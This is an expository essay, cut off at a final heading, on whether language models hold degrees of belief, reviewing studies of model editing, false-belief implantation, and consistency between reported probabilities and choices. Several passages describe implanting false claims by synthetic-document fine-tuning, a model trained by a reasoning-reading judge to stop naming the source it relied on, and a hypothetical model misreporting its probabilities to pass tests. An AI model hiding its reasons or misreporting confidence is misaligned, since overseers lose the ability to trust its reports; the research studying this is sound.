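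That requirement is stricter than probability theory, as they acknowledge. Suppose one author ranks three things as a, b, c, another as b, c, a, and a third as c, a, b. Two thirds put a before b, two thirds put b before c, but only one third put a before c. A network that reproduced these proportions would violate the requirement, since 1/3 is less than 4/9. Its credences would still be coherent, because they are the probabilities we would get by choosing one of the three rankings at random. But the networks also broke rules that do follow from the axioms. For example, their credence in a claim changed when the two sentences before it switched places.

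The networks then trained on their own output for 300 rounds. In each round, a network continued prompts built from the statements in which it had the highest credence, then trained on the well-formed sentences from its highest-scoring continuations and some of the original text. A network with high credence that a comes before b and that b comes before c may generate the sentence that a comes before c, and the next round of training raises its credence in that sentence. Over the rounds, the networks violated the product requirement less often, and their credences depended less on the order of the preceding sentences.

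Finally, Betz and Richardson introduced a sentence that contradicted something all 15 authors had agreed on. When they put it into a fifth of the prompts and let the self-training continue, the networks came to accept it fully. Their other credences moved towards their earlier credences conditional on the new sentence, though the conditional credences also moved, which they shouldn't do in ideal updating. Betz and Richardson call the networks "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". Without self-training, the networks did much worse. Those that trained on the new sentence alone accepted it but became badly incoherent, while those that trained on it alongside a list of their old beliefs ended up with credences near 0.5 in almost everything.

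In these networks, a change in one credence spread properly only when the network wrote out the consequences and then learned from what it had written. A functionalist can accept this as inference, because the functional role of a credence doesn't specify how long its effects may take or what steps they pass through. But a chatbot couldn't make inferences this way during a conversation, because its weights stay fixed. The artificial language also allowed only a few simple kinds of inference.

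### Editing one claim and checking the rest

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, used a richer world. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others, such as a person's occupation on where she studied. They trained a network of 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of text about this world. They then calculated what an ideal Bayesian agent would believe after reading the same text, before and after learning a new fact.

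The agent's credence in an occupation works like Ruth's credence in a cancellation. It is an average of how common the occupation is among people from each college, weighted by the agent's credences about which college the person attended. Suppose the agent is sure that a woman went to a college where 5 per cent of students become politicians, and then becomes 95 per cent confident that she went to one where 60 per cent do. Its credence that she is a politician should rise from 0.05 to

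0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.57.

Hase and colleagues edited the network by training it briefly on the new claim. In one case, they changed the college of a woman called Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The network accepted the new college and kept the old occupation. For all the edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the averages were:

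| Claim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probability error before | Probability error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited claim | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent claim, same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same property, another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent property, another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the ideal agent's most probable answer, and error is the average distance between the model's probability and the ideal agent's. The edits changed the edited claims as Hase and colleagues intended and left other subjects alone, but they almost never carried over to the claims that should have followed.

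This test is harder than it looks. The network was trained on sentences that stated Coates's occupation directly, and someone who knows that a friend produces films would not conclude that she is a politician on learning that she went to a different college. The ideal agent draws that conclusion because the program that generated the text picked an occupation separately for each sentence, from those typical of the person's college. The network could predict the text well by memorizing each person's occupation, without learning that rule.

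The network also failed a simpler test to which this objection doesn't apply. It gave a high probability to the edited sentence about Coates's college, but did not come to accept the same sentence followed by "is true". However, it had also handled "is true" badly before the edit. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might do better.

An edit might also change a model's reply to one prompt without changing its credence, just as Ruth could learn by rote to reply "Yes" when someone asks whether it will rain and still leave her umbrella at home. Hase and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and never requires a network to revise a belief, so a few more steps of similar training may not trigger any ability it has to revise one. If an edit doesn't spread, that counts against the inferential role only if we have some other reason to think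 the edit changed the credence.

### Deeper changes

More recent methods spread new claims much further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights linked to particular sentences, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true.

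They then asked questions that did not mention the claim. Some concerned direct consequences, such as safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens. Others called for rough estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document fine-tuning both led the model to use the false claim in its answers, although claims that contradicted basic science were harder to implant. Surgical editing mostly failed. This supports the suspicion that a claim's failure to spread to related answers can come from the editing method.

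However, the model may not have inferred the consequences. The invented documents used for fine-tuning came from descriptions that included background information and possible implications, so they might have covered safety in very hot kitchens.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) largely avoids this problem. Sutradhar and Roger trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact in a marked slot in the prompt before its documents. They then tested the model by filling the slot with a new false fact it had read nothing about. For most kinds of fact, the model used the new fact in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as models trained on documents about that fact. Since it had no such documents, it must have worked out at least some of the consequences itself.

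Their most striking figure is weaker evidence of inference. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the new fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts. But when the original model followed the fact, it almost always attributed it to the prompt. Much of the rise therefore probably came from the trained model leaving out the attribution rather than from a greater ability to use the fact.

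Both studies count how often a model's answers agree with a false claim, which is little evidence of its degrees of belief. A model might write a recipe for 450°F whether its credence in that temperature was 0.6 or 0.99. To test the inference clause for credences, researchers would need to implant claims at different strengths and check whether the probabilities of their consequences changed by the right amounts.

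### Related answers and resistance to pressure

If related beliefs support one another, an answer that fits with many others should be harder to change than an isolated one. Xu and colleagues tested this on the kind of question that models had answered correctly every time until misleading text lowered their accuracy. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected an average of about eight related facts, including ones it presupposes, ones it implies and ones on a similar theme. Facts related to Marcelo Viana's having been a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, for example, might concern the rest of his career.

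They gave each fact a score, based on how often a model answered the main question and the m related questions correctly over repeated samples:

S = p(main) × [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(m)]^(1/m)

If a model always gets the main question and seven of eight related questions right, but gets the eighth right only one time in ten, the score is 0.75. Xu and colleagues then took the main questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores with the 35 per cent with the lowest. After misleading remarks from simulated peers, accuracy fell by these percentages:

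| Model | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 | 28.3 |

Answers with well-known neighbours were more stable in every model. The gap in stability was similar when the misleading text came from sources such as blogs and academic papers, and it did not shrink in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

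The result fits the idea that beliefs support one another but doesn't establish it. The score measures whether the model gets the related questions right, and it might do so for the same reason that its main answer is firm, for instance because its training text covered the subject thoroughly. The answers could then be as independent of one another as the three figures that Model B took from the newspaper. To test for support, an experimenter would have to change the model's view of the related questions and see whether its main answer became easier to dislodge.

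Xu and colleagues trained a model to be more stable by a different route. They used 100 facts that it had got wrong and trained it to give the same answer to each question whatever related or unrelated text came first. Its accuracy under misleading text was 60.6 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the better of two ordinary training methods. This shows that stability can come directly from training, without the related facts serving as reasons. Stability also isn't always desirable, because an answer that no text could change would fail the updating clause. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to protect errors from correction.

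### Reasoning in writing

If a reasoning model writes that the pitch will be dry with probability 0.8 and that the visitors will come with probability 0.9, both figures are in its context window when it writes 0.72 for both. Earlier answers can shape later ones in the same conversation, which may partly explain why the stronger models that Filbry and colleagues tested were mostly coherent within a single conversation but not across separate ones.

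In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder mainly try to infer a single degree of belief from many responses, but they also report a branching experiment on the effect of written reasoning. They tested two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, on the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden killer, on screening for kidney disease, and on predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked a model to reason about how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf, without settling on a number. For each case they sampled five different stretches of reasoning, then asked for a probability five separate times after each one.

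Probabilities that followed the same stretch of reasoning clustered together. On average over 30 cases, the shared reasoning explained about half of the variance in the probabilities for a case. That is what we would see if the average answer varied from one stretch to another with a standard deviation of 0.1, and individual answers varied around each average by the same amount:

0.1²/(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5.

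The weights and the case description stayed the same, so the stretches of reasoning differed only because tokens were sampled at random. The experiment therefore shows that different reasoning caused different probabilities, which comparing finished answers could not have shown. The reasoning also affected decisions. Probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same stretch of reasoning, though they were usually still informative about each other when they followed different stretches about the same case.

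The experiment doesn't show how the reasoning had its effect. Reasoning that ends "this player is almost certainly the werewolf" would produce a high probability even if nothing earlier in it supported that conclusion. In that case, the last step only converts words into a number, and any inference took place earlier in the text.

Such an inference requires both the network and the text. The text holds the intermediate results, and the network works out each next step from them, much as someone doing long multiplication writes down the partial products and works from them. The inference therefore belongs to the instance, as updating does when a model works out its new probability in writing. The same doubt applies here, since a model could write that the probability of a dry pitch is 0.4 and not rely on that figure when it advises someone whether to drive to the ground.

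Written reasoning is faithful if it shows what produced the answer. There is good evidence that written reasoning affects answers, though not always for the better. Misleading text from cited sources lowered Qwen3's accuracy on the high-scoring facts by 33.9 per cent when Xu and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, and by 14.6 per cent when it answered directly.

Longer reasoning can also make very little difference. Slocum and colleagues used documents to implant false claims in Qwen3-32B, then told it to examine its beliefs critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The extra reasoning hardly changed how often the model affirmed the claims, and once it had adopted a view early in its reasoning, it rarely abandoned it. On the temperature for baking cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. The reasoning may only have elaborated an answer the model had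 already settled on. But we would expect the same behaviour if a firm premise were guiding its inferences, since someone who is sure of 450°F should still be sure after thinking for longer, unless she remembers something that counts against it.

Sutradhar and Roger found a clearer failure of faithfulness. In a second stage of training, they rewarded their model for acting on the fact in the prompt without naming the prompt as its source. The judge that gave the rewards read the written reasoning as well as the answer. The model then mentioned the source less often, even with new facts and types of question, although it was still getting the facts from the prompt. Even before this stage, it sometimes invented authorities to support those facts. So its written reasoning could correctly show how a conclusion followed from a fact but misrepresent why the model accepted that fact.

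A system can satisfy the inference clause without explaining itself accurately, and people often give wrong accounts of where their opinions came from. Researchers therefore can't confirm an inference just by reading the model's stated reasoning. But they can replace the 0.8 in that reasoning with 0.4, let the model continue from there, and see whether its final figure falls from 0.72 to 0.36.

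## Do reported probabilities match what a model chooses?

Ruth's choice about her umbrella depends on how much she minds getting wet as well as on her credence in rain, so the choice alone doesn't reveal her credence. The same problem arises when a model reports a probability of 0.3 that a patient has heart disease and then diagnoses heart disease. Those two answers would be consistent for a doctor who thinks a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, so we could call the model inconsistent only if we knew what it was trying to achieve.

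### Would any preferences fit?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* deals with this problem by not assuming particular preferences. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a diagnosis based on the same description. They used separate conversations because stating a probability can change what a person then chooses. They also knew whether each patient had the condition. They then tested whether any preferences could lead an agent with the reported credences to make those diagnoses.

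People don't reliably pick the option with the highest expected utility, so it would be too strict to require this of a model. Yamin and colleagues instead describe a near-rational agent, which chooses how often to take each action. It picks the frequencies q(a) that maximize

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q).

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a according to the agent's own credences, and C(q) is a penalty that depends only on the frequencies q. Different penalties describe different kinds of imperfection. With one standard penalty, the agent chooses actions by a softmax over their expected utilities, so better actions are more likely but not certain. With another, the agent is penalized for departing from a default policy, as a model is in many kinds of fine-tuning.

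The agent can have any preferences, except that the utility of a diagnosis may depend only on whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the description. Without this restriction, some set of preferences would fit any behaviour. If a model diagnosed heart disease in everyone over 70, for example, we could say that it likes diagnosing people over 70. The drawback is that if a model really did have that taste, its diagnoses would carry information about who was ill, since heart disease is more common in older people. The test would then treat that information as something the model's credence should have contained.

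### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Whatever its preferences and costs, a near-rational agent's choices must satisfy two conditions. Sufficiency requires that, given the reported probability p, the action a is independent of the outcome θ:

a ⊥ θ | p

Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If those reports include everything the model knows about each patient's risk, the disease should be about equally common in the two groups. But suppose 20 of the 40 have it and only 10 of the 60 do. The reports are well calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients have the disease, yet the model was distinguishing between patients in a way its reports didn't reflect.

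A near-rational agent's own credences can't fall short like this, because the patient's description affects the agent's choice only through its credence, and any remaining randomness has nothing to do with who is ill. Risk aversion can't explain a failure either. Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency also holds for agents who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people exaggerate losses and distort probabilities, because those agents' choices also depend on the patient only through their credences.

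Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy. A program that reports a random number and makes a random diagnosis would pass, because its actions carry no information about anything. Monotonicity therefore requires choices to move with the reports. Let d(a) be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well, and let q(a|p) be how often the model takes action a when it reports p. For any two reported probabilities p < p′,

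Σ q(a|p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a|p′) d(a).

If diagnosing the condition and ruling it out are the only options, the model must diagnose it at least as often when it reports a higher probability. If the model can also defer, it may defer most often at middling probabilities, so the requirement applies instead to the average of a value, d, assigned to each action. Suppose d is 1 for a positive diagnosis, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for a negative diagnosis. A model that makes 10 per cent positive diagnoses and defers 20 per cent of the time when it reports 0.2 has an average of 0.2. If it makes 60 per cent positive diagnoses and defers 30 per cent of the time when it reports 0.6, the average rises to 0.75, so it meets the requirement. The experimenters don't need to know d, because they search for any values that make the average rise with the reported probability, and a model fails only if there are none.

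To see why a near-rational agent must satisfy this condition, compare its frequencies q at credence p with its frequencies q′ at credence p′. At p, it does at least as well with q as it would with q′, and at p′ the reverse is true. When we add the two inequalities, the costs cancel, which leaves

(p′ − p) × [Σ q′(a) d(a) − Σ q(a) d(a)] ≥ 0.

Since p′ is greater than p, the expression in square brackets can't be negative.

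Conversely, if a model's reports and choices satisfy both conditions, we can construct a near-rational agent that behaves in the same way and has the reported probabilities as its credences. Because the choices are monotonic, a theorem in convex analysis guarantees a cost function that makes the model's observed frequencies optimal at every credence. This step allows a slightly wider class of cost functions, under which several sets of frequencies can tie for best. Because the report is sufficient, the model's choices at a given report are independent of who is ill, so the agent only has to match their frequencies. The two conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient for the model to be indistinguishable, on these cases, from a near-rational agent with the reported credences. No other test of the same reports and choices could tell the model from such an agent without assuming something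 about the model's preferences.

### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues used four diagnostic tasks. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, came from real records. The other two, on fever and on colic in crying infants, came from probability models that an expert in paediatric medicine had built. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each task, and repeated each case five times. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

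All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test, because the 95 per cent interval for the information that the action carried about the outcome beyond the report was entirely above zero. To judge the size of the failures, the researchers also trained a statistical model to predict who was ill, first from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions, averaged over the four tasks. It also shows the average monotonicity margin, which is the smallest rise in the average of d between neighbouring fifths of the reported probabilities, using the most favourable values of d. A negative margin violates monotonicity.

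| Model | Fall in error (%) | 95% interval | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2 | −1.2 to 13.5 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9 | 1.3 to 8.5 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1 | −4.8 to 15.1 | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2 | 6.1 to 24.3 | 0.074 |

In the example of the 100 patients, knowing the action would reduce the squared error from 0.21 to 0.183, or by 13 per cent. Llama's reports therefore left out roughly as much information as the reports in that example, and the other models' reports left out less than half as much. Knowing the action clearly reduced the error in only 8 of the 16 pairings. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16 per cent on average, and smallest for fever, at 2 per cent.

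The prediction error is probably a better guide than the information measure to how serious the failures are. Repetitions of a case involve the same patient and outcome, so a test that counts them as separate patients can exaggerate the link between action and outcome. The researchers prevented this in the prediction test by keeping all of a patient's repetitions together in either the training data or the test data.

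Choices rose strictly with the reported probability in 9 of the 16 pairings, and six more were consistent with the weaker condition that choices never fell. Only Llama on fever clearly violated that condition. A model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would also satisfy it, so meeting it is little evidence that a credence guided the choices. GPT-5 may have done something like this when it diagnosed diabetes with minimal reasoning, since its margin was zero and its actions added nothing to the predictions.

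A credence should also not depend on what it will be used for. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities again, telling the model that they would score its estimate by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the reports changed about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated. Llama's typically changed by 0.22, more than twice the 0.10 between repetitions.

Finally, they tested whether each reported probability was the right weighted average of the model's conditional probabilities, as Ruth's credence in a cancellation was. This rule is the law of iterated expectation:

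P(θ|x) = Σ P(θ|x, z) P(z|x)

Here x is the information the model has about the patient and z is something it doesn't yet have, such as the patient's age group. The models typically departed from this rule by substantially more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the choice tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A reported probability can therefore be a good guide to a model's choices and still fit badly with its other reports, which matters for an account that requires one state to play every part of the credence role.

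### Noise in the reports

A report can fail the sufficiency test even if a credence guides every choice. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 for one group of patients and 0.4 for another, but its reports are noisy and it sometimes reports 0.3 for patients in both groups. Among the patients with a report of 0.3, it will diagnose heart disease more often in the second group, who are also more often ill. The diagnosis then carries information that the report lacks, even though the model reports its credence honestly, if imprecisely. The reports in this study typically varied by about 0.10 between repetitions, so noise probably explains some of the failures. Reports and diagnoses also came from separate conversations, and different instances of a model may have different credences about the same patient, as the experiment with branching reasoning suggested.

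Calibration wouldn't solve this problem, because it changes the number attached to a report without separating patients who received the same report. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports, the extra information in the actions rose in 15 of the 16 pairings, probably because their method can turn different reports into the same number and so lose information.

### Inferring a degree of belief from many answers

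Smolin and Wilder allow for noise by treating every answer, including a reported probability, as an imperfect reading of one underlying number, z. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they interpret z as the model's latent degree of belief in a claim and estimate it from many answers about the same case. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z),

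with β above 0. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z equal −α/β, and that value of z is its fitted decision threshold. A larger β means that the model switches more sharply around the threshold. A reported probability varies randomly around z. The answers are otherwise independent, so z has to account for every connection between them.

Smolin and Wilder drew 500 cases from each of three areas (kidney disease, Werewolf and social science experiments) and gave nine language models 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the claim was, as a number, as one of five probability ranges, or on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease or vote against a player in Werewolf. The researchers fitted α and β on some of the cases, then used new cases to test whether the three probability answers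 predicted the decisions and vice versa.

The main measure of success was concordance. If a language model gave different answers in two cases, concordance is the chance that the predictions put those cases in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions tended to rise with z only weakly and noisily.

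The formula's simplicity matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode almost any pattern of answers in one number. Using two underlying numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions, nor did replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate for types of decision and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. This is good evidence that one quantity underlies these models' answers, though it doesn't show what that quantity is inside the network.

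They also repeated the sufficiency test with z in place of the reported probability. For the most capable models, the remaining connection between decisions and outcomes averaged less than 5 per cent, relative to how common the outcome was. However, they had estimated z partly from the decisions, so this test was easier than the one the reported probabilities had failed.

The figure of over 90 per cent for the best models is the share of the other answers' improvement over chance (a concordance of 0.5) that a single report recovers. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.92 and the reported probability alone gave 0.88, the report would have recovered 0.38/0.42, or about 90 per cent. A single report was a significantly worse summary for weaker models, whose choices were also less predictable.

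### Three versions of one decision

Twelve of the 13 decision prompts formed matched sets of three. Each set presented one decision in different terms, as in this example about kidney disease:

- a cut-off: screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3 per cent;
- a bet: accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not;
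- costs: decide whether to screen the patient if missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm.

Let p be the model's credence that the patient has kidney disease. The expected value of the bet is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive if p is above 1/3. If a false alarm costs 1, screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has an expected cost of 2p, so screening is also better if p is above 1/3. At a credence of 0.4, the bet is worth 0.2 points, and the expected cost is 0.6 with screening and 0.8 without. A model that follows the instructions and maximizes points should therefore act in all three versions. The other sets used odds of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to cut-offs of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

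Smolin and Wilder compared the cut-off that each prompt implied with the fitted threshold at which the model switched. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they use as illustrations, came closest to the implied cut-offs, and the wording had little effect on its threshold. Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B followed the cut-offs less closely. In weaker models, the threshold shifted with the wording and was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent cut-off or set of costs.

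Suppose a weak model's threshold is 1/3 for the cut-off and 0.5 for the bet, and β is 4 in both cases. For a patient with z = 0.4, it would recommend screening about three times in four but accept the bet only about one time in six. If it had also reported a probability of 0.4, we might conclude that it has no stable credence, since it usually turned down a bet that was favourable at that probability. But one value of z explains both choices. The threshold for the bet may be higher because the model dislikes bets, as many people do, or because it is bad at converting odds into probabilities. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them directly as probabilities. Preferences could also explain a shifted threshold for the bet, but not for an explicit cut-off, where the model only has to decide whether the probability is high enough.

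### Models that act against their stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured confidence by token probabilities, repeated sampling or reported probabilities. In one test, the models had $100 to bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, at prices set by the site's own probabilities. The models were prompted to maximize either expected money or expected logarithmic utility, on which an extra dollar is worth less the richer one is.

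Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could work out the best bet. If the price implies that a fair coin has a 0.25 chance of landing heads, someone maximizing expected money should bet all $100 on heads, and someone with logarithmic utility should bet a third of it. GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini 2.5 found the best bet every time. The models did much worse on the real questions. Each model bet on the side favoured by its measured confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

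Some of this gap may be rational. The prompts that measured confidence did not mention the market's probability, while the betting prompts did, and someone who learns that the market's probability differs from hers should usually move towards it. That would explain bets smaller than her original confidence called for, but not bets on the opposite side, because moving towards the market's probability doesn't take her past it. Noise could also produce some reversals. If a model is maximizing money, the best bet jumps from $100 on one side to $100 on the other as its confidence crosses the market's probability, so a small error in measuring its confidence near that point can look like a complete reversal. But noise alone would put about half the bets on the wrong side at worst, and the GPT models did worse. They might, for example, have backed whichever side had the higher market probability.

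Two other tests did not depend on the models' handling of odds. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them that their answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should search or give way more often when it is less confident, whatever its threshold for doing so. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 means that searching or giving way always became rarer as confidence rose. Most scores were positive but moderate. In the search test, Mistral's model scored about zero with reported probabilities, and Llama 3.1 8B scored about zero with token probabilities. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored best when users challenged them, but the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

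Better calibration did not reliably lead to more consistent choices. Across the tests, consistency had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. Consistency did improve when Pal and colleagues asked the open models to state their confidence along with their answer. The models' scores for handling challenges, measured by repeated sampling, rose by 0.19. This may be because the stated confidence stayed in the context window, where it could influence the model's reply to the challenge.

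Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found an even clearer gap in somewhat newer models. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. If c is the model's confidence in its answer, then answering is worth

c − λ(1 − c),

so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 if a mistake costs 1 point, 0.91 if it costs 10, and 0.99 if it costs 100. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but the models almost never declined to answer. On a set of very hard academic questions with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 0.51, so it should have declined most of them. It made the choice that its own reported confidence called for only 19 per cent of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer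 made almost no difference.

The models' reported confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty rose, which is what we should expect of a credence, although Wang and colleagues count it as a further failure to respond to the penalty. Ruth shouldn't think rain more likely because getting wet would ruin her coat. She should instead need to be more confident that it will stay dry before she leaves her umbrella behind, and the models made no such change.

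### Why the results differ

The four studies set different choices, and they have different standards for whether a choice agrees with a credence.

| Study | Choices | Goal in the prompt | Standard of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamin and colleagues | Diagnose, rule out or defer | None | Choices carry no extra information and rise with the report |
| Smolin and Wilder | Screen, vote, bet and others | Usually a cut-off, odds or costs | One number predicts the answers |
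| Pal and colleagues | Bet, search or keep an answer | To maximize utility, or to search if unsure | Bets close to the best one, or more searching and giving way at low confidence |
| Wang and colleagues | Answer or decline | To maximize points | Choices match an exact threshold |

Some of the disagreement comes from the studies' different standards. Concordance measures whether a model puts cases in the right order, so it can be high even if the model switches at the wrong point. A model that accepts a 2:1 bet only when its credence is above 0.5 could have a concordance near 1, but a test that compares its choices with the best bet would count them as wrong whenever its credence was between 1/3 and 0.5. Pal and colleagues also compared choices with only one measure of confidence at a time, whereas Smolin and Wilder could reduce noise by combining several answers.

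The tasks matter too. Smolin and Wilder's prompts described the patient, game or experiment in detail. Pal and colleagues used forecasting questions that had opened after the models' training data ended, so the models' opinions may have been less stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that declining to answer may also go against a strong habit models acquire in training. In Yamin and colleagues' terms, a near-rational agent with a strong disincentive to depart from its default policy might answer every question at almost any penalty. Such an agent could still have credences, but they would have almost no influence on whether it answered.

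Differences between the models are also part of the explanation. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence improves with general ability, and their strongest models are newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested. Yamin and colleagues also found the largest failures of sufficiency in Llama, the weakest of their models. But ability isn't the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. On the best current evidence, a strong model's reported probability is a good guide to its choices when it judges a case described in the prompt, but a much poorer guide when it decides whether to trust its own answer.

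Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. Their measures may not capture the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to capture. Smolin and Wilder's results support the first explanation for the strongest models, because a model with no stable degree of belief would not make choices that fit one number so well. For weaker models, both explanations remain plausible.

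### What a model could pass without

Suppose a model halves every probability before reporting it, perhaps to reassure its users, so that credences of 0.6 and 0.4 become reports of 0.3 and 0.2. The reports satisfy sufficiency because they separate the same patients as the credences do, and monotonicity because they keep the same order. The model would be indistinguishable from an honest one that has lower credences and gives more weight to missed cases. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model, and they describe passing as closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving it.

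Prompts with explicit cut-offs make this kind of misreporting harder to hide. A model told to screen anyone whose probability is at least 33.3 per cent would reveal the discrepancy by screening the patient for whom it had reported 0.3. But a model could still hide its credences by acting on the false figures throughout the test. Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that they were too low, but it would not distinguish misreporting from an honest underestimate of the risk.

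A model could also pass if separate mechanisms in the network produced its reports and its diagnoses, as long as training had made both accurate. The choice clause requires the credence to help cause the choice, and researchers can check that only by changing the network's internal state.

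## Do internal confidence states cause what a model does?

For a functionalist, a credence has to help produce choices, not just predict them. Suppose a doctor writes a probability of heart disease in each patient's file but makes her diagnosis by habit. If the figure and the habit both respond to the same symptoms, the figures will predict her diagnoses without affecting them, so a functionalist wouldn't count them as credences. We can't easily look inside a person to check whether a state affects their choices. In a language model, researchers can read a quantity from the activations, change it, and see whether the model then does something different.

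### Probing and steering

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many examples and record its activations at one layer and one token. They then fit a simple formula that predicts some fact about each example from the recorded numbers. If the fact is whether the model's answer is right, the usual formula is

log-odds of a right answer = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Fitting the formula sets w and b and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers prefer a simple formula because a powerful one might compute the answer itself, and they want to detect what the network has already computed.

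A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts the truth, but not that the model uses it. That information may also be quite unlike a belief. Suppose a model's activations record each patient's age, and older patients have heart disease more often. A probe trained to predict heart disease could do well by reading the age, even if the model never used age to assess heart disease risk. The probe, not the model, would then be inferring heart disease from age. A probe trained on the truth also has the wrong target wherever the model is mistaken, because it learns to predict the correct answer rather than the model's mistaken credence.

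Steering tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers often average the activations over examples where the model is confident and subtract the average over examples where it isn't. This gives a direction v. While the model processes a new question, they add a multiple of v to its activations:

new h = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more confident, and a negative α should make it less confident. If the output changes as predicted, and equally large changes elsewhere have no such effect, then something along that direction influences the output.

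Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used both methods to find where a reported probability comes from. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer with phrases such as "Almost certain". The experiments favoured the view that the network computes its confidence as it finishes answering and looks up the result later, rather than computing it only when the prompt asks for it. Steering at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating also worked, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Since a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, the network had stored something about its confidence before it reached the request for a rating.

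They also copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Replacing a confident answer's activations with those from an unconfident one lowered the rating, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two confident answers had no comparable effect.

The token after the line break shows why a probe is not enough to establish causation. Probes could read both the model's confidence and the correctness of its answer there, but steering at that token did not change the rating, so the model wasn't using that information, at least not there. The steering that did work changed only what the model reported, so it doesn't establish that the stored confidence affects any choice.

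### Choosing whether to answer

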